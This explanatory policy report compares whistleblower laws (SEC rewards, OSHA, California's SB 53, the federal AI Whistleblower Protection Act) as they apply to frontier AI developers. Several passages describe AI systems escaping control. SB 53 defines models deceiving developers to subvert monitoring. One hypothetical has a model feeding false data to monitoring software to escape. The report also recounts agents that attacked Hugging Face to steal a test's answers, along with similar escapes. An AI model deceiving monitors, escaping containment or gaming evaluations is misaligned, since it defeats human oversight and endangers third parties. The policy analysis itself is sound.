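The SEC does more than cover whistleblowers' losses. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires it to pay people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money the agency collects, shared if several people qualify. The payments come from a fund financed entirely by sanctions on violators, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

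If the maximum award is unlikely to exceed $5 million, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30%. Otherwise it weighs how important the information was and how much the person helped. Whistleblowers need not report inside their company first, but doing so can raise the award. Taking part in the misconduct or waiting too long to report it can lower the award. The penalty for delay matters because a percentage reward gives people a motive to let the damage grow. The SEC cut eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025.

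In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people (Randall, *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026*, 2026). Since 2011, the SEC has ordered more than $11 billion in financial remedies in cases that relied at least partly on whistleblowers. The table draws on a comparison in *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises financial companies.

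| Fiscal year | Tips | Total awards | Recipients | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 25,000 | $255 million | 47 | $2.1 billion |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 billion (SEC's adjusted figure) |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | over $158 million | 65 | $343 million |

The average award in 2026 was about $2.4 million, but there was only one recipient for every 400 tips. That ratio is only a rough guide to a tipster's chances, because cases take years and a few people send tips in bulk. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025. Smoak (2026), writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the agency has become stingier with awards even though the total more than doubled. Falling penalties could also shrink future awards, since every award is a share of a sanction.

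Rewards can also deter misconduct before anyone claims one, if managers expect subordinates to report them. Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work* describes 2022 research by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, who concluded that the SEC programme had deterred accounting fraud. Deterrence would be especially valuable for AI, where a penalty after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent the harm.

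### Nuclear, aviation and other safety laws

US safety law mostly protects whistleblowers without paying them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, enforces the whistleblower provisions of 25 federal statutes, including those for nuclear power, airlines, railways and pipelines. In one case, OSHA found that a company had wrongfully dismissed a pipeline inspector, and ordered it to take the inspector back and pay more than $35,000 in lost wages, interest and damages. An order like that at best restores what the employee lost, so employees who rely on these laws gain nothing financially by reporting.

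Protection alone can still save lives. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) studied US states that made an exception to employers' right to dismiss staff at will, forbidding them to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. The spread of this exception explains 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Some of that may be due to the injury claims rather than the whistleblowing, but the study measures deaths, which are a better test of a safety law than the number of complaints.

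Johnson and colleagues studied whistleblower protection, while Berger and Lee studied rewards. The studies covered different industries and outcomes, so they don't show which works better. Safety regulators also differ from an AI regulator in that they can often inspect a reported hazard, such as an unguarded machine or a corroded pipe, and judge it against an established standard. An employee's report adds to what safety inspectors already see, but at a frontier developer it may be the only information a regulator gets.

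### False reports

Low rates of internal reporting and settlement don't necessarily support the usual objection to whistleblower rewards, which is that they encourage people to make things up or report weak suspicions in the hope of a windfall. In the sample of False Claims Act lawsuits studied by Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before going to the government, and only 30% of the suits ended in a settlement. But people were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate, so bypassing such a company can be sensible. A true claim can also fail for lack of evidence.

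*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined what happened after US appeals court decisions increased whistleblowers' financial incentive to sue. The number of lawsuits rose, and so did the share that the government joined and the share that settled. If the money had mainly attracted bad claims, both shares should have fallen. One drawback of the extra reports was that the government's investigations took longer. Dyck and colleagues had earlier found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detection without increasing frivolous suits.

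False reports may also do less harm to companies than critics fear. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Meritless Whistleblower Claims Hurt Companies and Shareholders?* (2023) describes a study of financial misconduct claims filed under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act between 2010 and 2016. In the study, claims with merit reduced a company's market value, but meritless claims had no significant link to it. This evidence is less direct because the claims were filed under a law that protects whistleblowers rather than one that pays them.

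Beri and Baker argue that what matters is how often false reports succeed, not how many people send them. Their reasoning can be put in a simple formula. Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule, and the fine is F. If it breaks the rule, the chance of a fine is p, and if it complies, a false report may still bring a fine with chance q. Breaking the rule pays whenever

G > (p − q) × F.

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking a rule, and the fine is $50 million. If the chance of being fined is 30% for breaking the rule (p) and 5% for complying (q), breaking it adds $12.5 million in expected fines, so the company should comply. If careless investigators let q rise to 15%, the added expected fine falls to $7.5 million and cheating becomes profitable. Large numbers of false tips that the office correctly rejects don't change p or q, but they do use up staff time. Critics cited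 by Beri and Baker consider the SEC's office badly understaffed, with 30 to 50 employees for tens of thousands of tips a year.

Financial rewards might also lead people who would have reported on principle to see reporting as a transaction. Experiments on this effect have had conflicting results, according to a review that Beri and Baker cite. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks, and studies of the False Claims Act support this conclusion, at least for fraud.

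### What carries over to AI

Fraud usually leaves records. Investigators can compare a false invoice with the delivery, or a reported profit with the bank balance, and a court can then order repayment. Some AI breaches also leave records. If a framework requires a test before release, the company's files should show whether anyone ran it. Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India was a breach of the same kind. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could also help catch people who smuggle AI chips in violation of export controls, another offence that leaves records.

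But an insider may instead believe that a model has learned to hide its abilities, or that the next one will be too dangerous to contain. Two competent researchers could disagree about the same test results, and the event that would settle the matter may never happen. An office that rejected such warnings for lack of proof would discourage the people it most needs to hear from. However, penalising companies for every warning would raise q, the chance of punishing a company that had complied. The fraud studies offer little help here, because they could use a settlement or a regulator's finding as a sign that the claim was sound.

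Rewards set as a percentage of the money collected also pay nothing when none is collected. In fiscal 2025 the SEC recognised a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but paid no award because it had not yet collected any money. Most warnings about legal but dangerous conduct would also earn nothing, because there would be no fine. Even where there is a fine, it may be too small. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation does not quite reach the SEC's threshold for an award, so a report of a single violation would earn nothing if the same threshold applied. Thirty percent of the maximum would be $300,000, less than a fifth of what Kokotajlo gave up.

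Beri and Baker therefore want sanctions large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law, and suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 10–30% if the sanctions alone don't provide enough incentive. Economic theory supports a larger reward where the wrongdoer gains more from the offence and the whistleblower loses more by reporting it, and both are likely at a frontier developer. The award should stay below the sanction, because otherwise an employee and a company could break the law together and split the profit. Beri and Baker also warn that starting with very generous rewards might make companies more resistant to other oversight, such as audits. A legislature could instead pay a fixed sum for a useful warning, whether or not a fine followed, but someone would have to decide which unproven warnings were useful.

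Protection and advice don't depend on a fine. Beri and Baker propose a body that would tell potential whistleblowers whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, so an employee who is unsure whether a worrying result breaks any rule could ask before taking the risk of reporting it. They also recommend letting people report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform. Anonymity may be harder to preserve at a frontier developer than at the organisations in their sample, where the median workforce was about 38,000. If only a dozen people saw a test result, the company can guess who reported it.

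## California's SB 53

SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but offers them no financial reward. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two main parts. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act lists what developers must publish and report, and sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code protect employees who report dangers or violations. The employee protections depend heavily on the Transparency Act, because most of the reports they cover concern violations of that Act.

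### Who must report what

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Foundation models learn from broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many different tasks. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major modifications count toward the threshold, so a developer can pass it by continuing to train a smaller model. A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

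| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish a report on release with basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the part outside evaluators played |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, comply with it and review it at least once a year |
| Critical safety incidents | Tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
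| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
| Employees | Do not retaliate; give covered employees notice of their rights | Provide an anonymous internal reporting process |

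A developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the precautions that follow from them, outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. But the law sets no standard for any of them, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators. A developer must explain whether and how it manages these risks, but it decides how strict to be.

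The developer's promises then become binding. If a developer promises in its framework to have outside experts run a test before each release and then skips the test, it has violated the Transparency Act, and an engineer who knows about the missing test can report it under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Without that promise, skipping the test would not be a violation the engineer could report.

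In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group saw no sign that OpenAI had applied them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Because of that ambiguity, an OpenAI employee could have known exactly which safeguards the company had applied and still been unsure whether it had broken the law.

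A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the change and a justification, so the public version may differ from the one in force for up to a month. The developer may also remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from documents it publishes under the law, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only large frontier developers are liable for it. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident still breaks the law, and its employees may report it, but the Transparency Act sets no fine for the violation.

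### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. More than 50 people must be at risk of death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion of property at risk of damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

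- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not cover information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity by the federal government, or harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage to property.

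The Transparency Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or removes them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

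A developer therefore has to report a near miss only if it involves deception. If a model escaped its test environment through a security hole without deceiving or hurting anyone, its developer would not have to tell the state. The 24-hour deadline has the same limitation because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Except in cases of deception, a developer has to report within 24 hours only if someone has already been harmed and more harm is imminent.

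The Labor Code defines both terms slightly more broadly. Its definitions cover foundation models in general, so an employee of a frontier developer can also warn about the company's less powerful models. A theft of weights that damages only property also counts as a critical safety incident under the Labor Code. This broader definition of an incident does not add to what companies must report, but it affects which employees receive the stronger protection.

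### Two tiers of protection

Section 1102.5 protects all employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of law. That includes violations of the Transparency Act, such as a misleading statement about safety tests, a missing incident report or a framework changed without a published justification. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's major success because it greatly increases the number of safety problems that employees can report to the authorities.

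Covered employees may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The phrase resembles the federal "substantial and specific danger" standard, but the link to catastrophic risk makes it much narrower. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists when reporting it, and remains protected even if the disaster never happens.

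SB 53 defines covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI finds it unclear how many people that includes. The definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the Labor Code counts a theft of model weights that damages property as a critical safety incident. It could also be limited to the safety team, or even to the team members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but a court may have to decide, and an employee who wrongly assumes they are covered could lose their job before it does.

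Neither tier protects contractors or the staff of outside evaluation companies. LawAI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as employees. The protections also apply only to employment contracts under California law. They do not extend to family members, which could deter people from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in the AI industry.

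### Where a report can go

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee need not try the company first. Section 1102.5 allows employees to report violations of law to any government or law enforcement agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. LawAI points out that a covered employee who warns that office about a danger that breaks no law has no clear protection, even though companies send their incident reports there.

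SB 53 does not define "federal authority". Tech Policy Press noted that the term might not include a member of Congress, and that the law does not specify whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It probably means California's, because Section 1107.1 lets covered employees use a hotline run by California's Attorney General, and the Transparency Act requires "the Attorney General" to report to the state legislature.

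LawAI also criticises the law for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality when employees report to the state. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, though, officials must keep a hotline caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review. After that, the Attorney General may pass covered employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. In doing so, the Attorney General must weigh risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the law doesn't list the risk to the employee.

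Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test in India only by accident. If a large developer's framework contained a similar approval rule today, an employee's internal report about a breach would have to reach the directors within about three months.

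The company still has a lot of control over the process. SB 53 does not define "reasonable", so a company could let its own lawyers handle reports, although their duty is to the company. The law also does not explicitly forbid managers from looking for the source of an anonymous report, and LawAI expects that they could often find it, especially if only covered employees can use the process. Someone who loses their anonymity may be unprotected, because good faith is enough to use the internal process, but section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause for the belief.

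SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing agreements that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but SB 53 wouldn't prevent the company from using it to restrict what the employee told a journalist.

### What an employee can win

An employee who sues for retaliation under section 1107.1 must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the protected report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate and independent reasons. Because the developer holds most of the records, this higher standard helps the employee when the developer gives another explanation for a dismissal, such as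 poor performance or mishandling of data.

The employee can also ask for a temporary injunction, and need only show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. A judge could, for example, order the company to reinstate the employee while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order, but the company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. If the employee wins the case, the court may order the company to pay reasonable legal fees.

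It is less certain whether the employee can also win damages. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal publication, describes the relief as limited to injunctions and legal fees, while LawAI expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages. Section 1107.1 mentions only injunctions and fees, but it preserves employees' remedies under other laws, so an employee who reports a violation can also sue under section 1102.5. A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law can't rely on section 1102.5, so their claim to damages looks weaker.

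California's Labor Commissioner can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. A company with just enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer takes in that much about every 11 minutes. LawAI does not expect such a fine to deter anyone, so the main deterrent is the threat of a private lawsuit. Damages therefore matter a great deal, particularly to employees with valuable shares. SB 53 doesn't define retaliation or address taking back an employee's shares. Taking back vested shares because of a protected report would presumably count as retaliation, but the law would be clearer if it made this explicit.

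### Three witnesses to one escape

Suppose that a large frontier developer's model gets out of the isolated system where the company is using it. Staff shut the model down the next day, before it hurts anyone. Three weeks later, the company has still not told the state. A safety researcher, an employee in accounts, and a contract tester know this.

Whistleblowers' rights depend on how the model escaped. If it fed false information to the monitoring software, outside any test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company had to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and its failure to do so is a violation. If the model simply found an open network connection, the company had no duty to report.

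| | The model used deception, so the company had to report | The model used no deception, so the company had no duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | May tell any government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, or use the anonymous internal process | May tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a suitable covered colleague, but only about a danger large enough to be catastrophic |
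| Accounts employee | May tell any government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | Has no protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5 |
| Contracted tester | Has no protection from retaliation | Has no protection from retaliation |

The accounts employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, not proof of how the model escaped. Even that could be difficult, because incident reports are confidential and most staff would not know whether the company had filed one. LawAI sees a benefit in this, because it gives developers a reason to tell staff about the reports they file and so avoid unnecessary calls to the Attorney General. The employee may also be unable to use the anonymous process, since the company has to open it only to covered employees.

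The tester can still submit an incident report as a member of the public. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the tester's. If the tester has confidential evidence of a suspected violation, federal trade secret law gives some immunity for passing it to officials in confidence. But SB 53 does not stop the developer from ending the contract in response, or the tester's own employer from dismissing them to keep the developer as a customer.

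None of the three has explicit protection for going to the press, even if they believe disaster is imminent. The company could dismiss the employees, drop the tester and sue any of them for revealing confidential information. The researcher would be somewhat better off after first telling the Attorney General. If the researcher could show that this report contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for talking to a journalist. A clear breach of confidentiality might well be enough proof.

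### The changes of September 2025

Earlier versions of the bill would have protected the tester, as they covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill, removed everyone except employees. In its analysis, the Assembly committee acknowledged that this left auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, without protection.

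The analysis lists other changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, limited several kinds of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Without compulsory audits, fewer outsiders will examine the models, and those who do so under contract risk losing work if they report what they find, because the bill no longer protects contractors.

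It is hard to tell who wanted each change. Erik Mebust, a spokesman for State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his staff would not say who was responsible for particular edits.

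### A narrow law and its critics

Critics most often object to how large a danger a covered employee must foresee. LawAI notes that neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents would be enough. The clause on cyberattacks would not cover an attack that a person directed the model to carry out, however destructive. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a safety problem would cause.

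That overstates the burden, because the employee needs reasonable cause, not proof. The law also lets covered employees report a *danger* resulting from a catastrophic *risk*, so they can speak up before anyone is hurt, contrary to the San Francisco Public Press's report that employees mostly have protection only after harm has occurred. The requirement for actual harm appears in the definition of critical safety incidents, which determines what companies must report and who counts as a covered employee. LawAI argues more persuasively that because AI risks are new and hard to quantify, people who cannot tell whether a risk is large enough may stay silent.

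Business groups objected to the same provision for almost the opposite reason. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that existing law already protected employees who reported illegal acts, and that illegality gave everyone a clear standard. They wrote that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, so a "specific and substantial danger" would mean different things to different people. The phrase is open to interpretation, but a rule limited to illegal acts would not protect employees who warned about a danger that legislators hadn't foreseen. The high threshold does little to make the phrase clearer, because it is easier to judge whether a model could kill someone than whether it could kill more than 50 people in one incident.

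Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended its limits on whom it protects. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that "if you go too far", many more people could use the protections unfairly against companies. AI companies had warned that whistleblowers might reveal trade secrets or drag them into damaging disputes. LawAI accepts that there is also a case for concentrating protection on safety staff, who are likely to make better-informed reports.

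The concern about trade secrets would be a good argument against protecting every leak to the press. It is weaker against protecting reports to the Attorney General, because covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law and officials must consider trade secrets before sharing the reports. It also does little to justify excluding contractors, since a contracted safety tester already knows the secrets and may know more about a dangerous model than most of the developer's employees. As for unfair use, the studies of False Claims Act lawsuits found that larger rewards didn't lead to a large increase in weak claims, and SB 53 offers no reward.

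Other industries already operate under broader whistleblower laws. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws protect contractors as well as employees and cover safety hazards that break no rule. Wiener called SB 53 "a very bold new step" for protecting reports about lawful but unsafe practices. This protection was new for frontier AI, but US safety law had offered it in other industries for years.

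LawAI also objects that the law never explicitly protects public disclosure. A ban on leaks is easier to defend if the official channels work, but it is doubtful that they can work for dangers that break no law. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and no federal agency has established authority over these risks. A covered employee could make a protected report about a lawful but catastrophic danger, receive no useful response, and have no protected way to warn the public.

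The fine for a violation depends on how serious it is, up to a maximum of $1 million. For a large frontier developer, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so a company that wanted to release a profitable model early could treat a single fine as a minor cost. The business groups, however, thought $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

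Anthropic supported the bill, arguing more for its safety frameworks than for its whistleblower protections. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the company wrote that the leading developers already followed similar practices voluntarily, but that competition could tempt them to cut back. It argued that a law would hold them all to their promises.

### The first year

It is hard to tell which companies SB 53 covers, because the law creates no public register and outsiders must work out a company's status from what it discloses about its training and income. In late January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. A month earlier, the San Francisco Public Press had described Anthropic as one of the large companies subject to the law. The number of covered companies has probably grown as developers have trained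 larger models and earned more revenue. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify a company's status.

When the law took effect, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released an official reporting system and was taking reports through contact details on its website, according to Gray and Noveroske, two lawyers writing for companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still treats some basic matters as undecided in November 2026, including how officials should sort information about incidents and how detailed frameworks should be.

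SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the largest known incident so far, an attack by its agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. KQED reported that Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

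Because the incident caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, only the deception clause could have applied. The agents got around OpenAI's controls during an evaluation of their hacking ability, which was not designed to provoke deception. It is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. LawAI thought it "far from clear" whether California's law, or similar laws in New York and Illinois, required a report.

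Snow's answer could also affect employees. Suppose another developer had a similar escape and kept it secret. An employee outside the safety team would be protected only if they had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law, and the company could now cite a state official's view that such an attack need not be reported. Covered employees would be safer because they could describe the escape as a sign of catastrophic risk. The narrow definition of an incident therefore limits what ordinary employees can safely report, as well as what companies must disclose.

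The attack brought new criticism of the law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener thought Newsom was wrong to veto the broader SB 1047 and sign a narrower law. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed.

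California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed the company for details of its security, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). These steps followed an attack that Hugging Face and OpenAI had already disclosed, so they are not evidence that SB 53's whistleblower channels work.

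The first official figures on those channels are due in 2027. From 1 January, the Attorney General must report each year to the legislature and the governor, giving anonymised totals of the covered employees' reports it has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Until then, the exemption from the public records law makes it hard for outsiders to learn how many people have come forward.

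Even then the totals will be incomplete, because the Attorney General does not have to count reports from ordinary employees under section 1102.5, reports to federal authorities, or reports that stay inside a company. A low total could mean that developers are obeying the law, that internal channels are solving problems, or that employees are afraid to report.

California is already considering a stricter system. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises two laws the state has passed on auditing AI. One creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors, and the other sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. On 18 November 2026, state officials recommended that California set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, expand incident reporting and gain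 the power to shut models down in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The main proposals do not mention whistleblowers, but if they became law, each new duty for developers would create a new kind of violation, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported it. If developers had to report escapes like the one in July, for example, the accounts employee could report a failure to do so even when the model had deceived nobody. The contracted tester would still have no protection unless the legislature restored what it removed in September 2025.

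## Federal bills and other Western laws

California's SB 53 covers only jobs under California law. It protects safety staff who warn of a catastrophe, but other employees only if they report a violation. Congress could protect insiders across the country, including those who warn of dangers that break no law. A Senate bill from May 2025 would do so, but later House proposals focus on developers' duties and offer whistleblowers less. New York, Illinois and the European Union already protect many AI insiders through general whistleblower laws.

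### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Chris Coons of Delaware. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Coons argued that technology companies know much more than regulators about the harms of their products. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsor a companion bill in the House.

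The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. Its definition of AI includes most machine learning but excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors. A technician who worked with a hospital's diagnostic system would have the same protection as a researcher at OpenAI.

Insiders could report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. Poorly guarded model weights would qualify. A flaw that let a model escape by itself, or let users bypass its safeguards with prompts, probably would not, because nobody would acquire the system.

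The bill defines an AI violation as either a breach of AI-related federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A company can fail to respond to a danger without breaking any law, so the bill would protect warnings that most American whistleblower laws do not cover. An insider would need only a reasonable belief, and would stay protected even if it proved wrong.

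An insider could report to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, without reporting internally first. Inside the company, the insider could report to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or act. The list does not include the press, and it may not include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, because CAISI issues voluntary guidelines and is not a regulator. An employee who wanted CAISI's experts to see a test result would be safer sending it to a member of Congress as well.

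No contract could waive these rights. A company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, and it could not make a dismissed employee go through private arbitration before complaining to the government.

### From the Labor Department to federal court

Under S. 1792, an insider who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. The National Whistleblower Center's *AIWPA Statement* (2025) points out that whistleblowers in finance, tax and car safety already follow this procedure. The bill borrows the detailed rules from a law that protects airline workers. Under those rules, as under SB 53, the employer has the heavier burden of proof once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not delayed the case in bad faith, the employee may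 sue in federal district court and have a jury decide.

Employees could miss the bill's first deadline. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, read the bill as allowing a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation or three years after the employee learns the key facts, whichever is later, with an absolute limit of ten years. But the employee must first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The airline law allows only 90 days for that, and S. 1792 sets no other deadline, so an employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer before filing could lose the right to sue.

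An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The value of double back pay depends on whether it covers shares, which make up much of the pay at frontier developers. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median engineer at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Over a year out of work, that engineer would lose $240,000 to $312,000 in salary. Doubling the salary alone would give $480,000 to $624,000, which is roughly the whole year's pay including shares. If a court also counted the shares as back pay, the award would be about $1.1 million. The bill does not mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues find that courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. They want the bill to name equity, partly because a $600,000 payout would be negligible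 for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

### "Substantial and specific danger"

The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, who have had its protection for more than three decades. Congress later used the same words to protect employees of federal contractors. Several frontier developers sell to the government, so some of their staff may already have the right to report a danger that breaks no law, though it is less clear how closely the danger must relate to the government contract.

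Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. They do not protect warnings about a danger that is negligible, remote or too vague to involve any particular person, place or thing. In a leading case, Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that understaffing was endangering the public. For example, she said that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, and she won her job back the following year.

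In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider the federal standard much broader than the one in SB 53 because it could cover an ordinary rise in road accidents, whereas SB 53 requires a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. They argue that the federal standard also suits AI better because the risks are so uncertain, and an engineer would not have to estimate a death toll before reporting.

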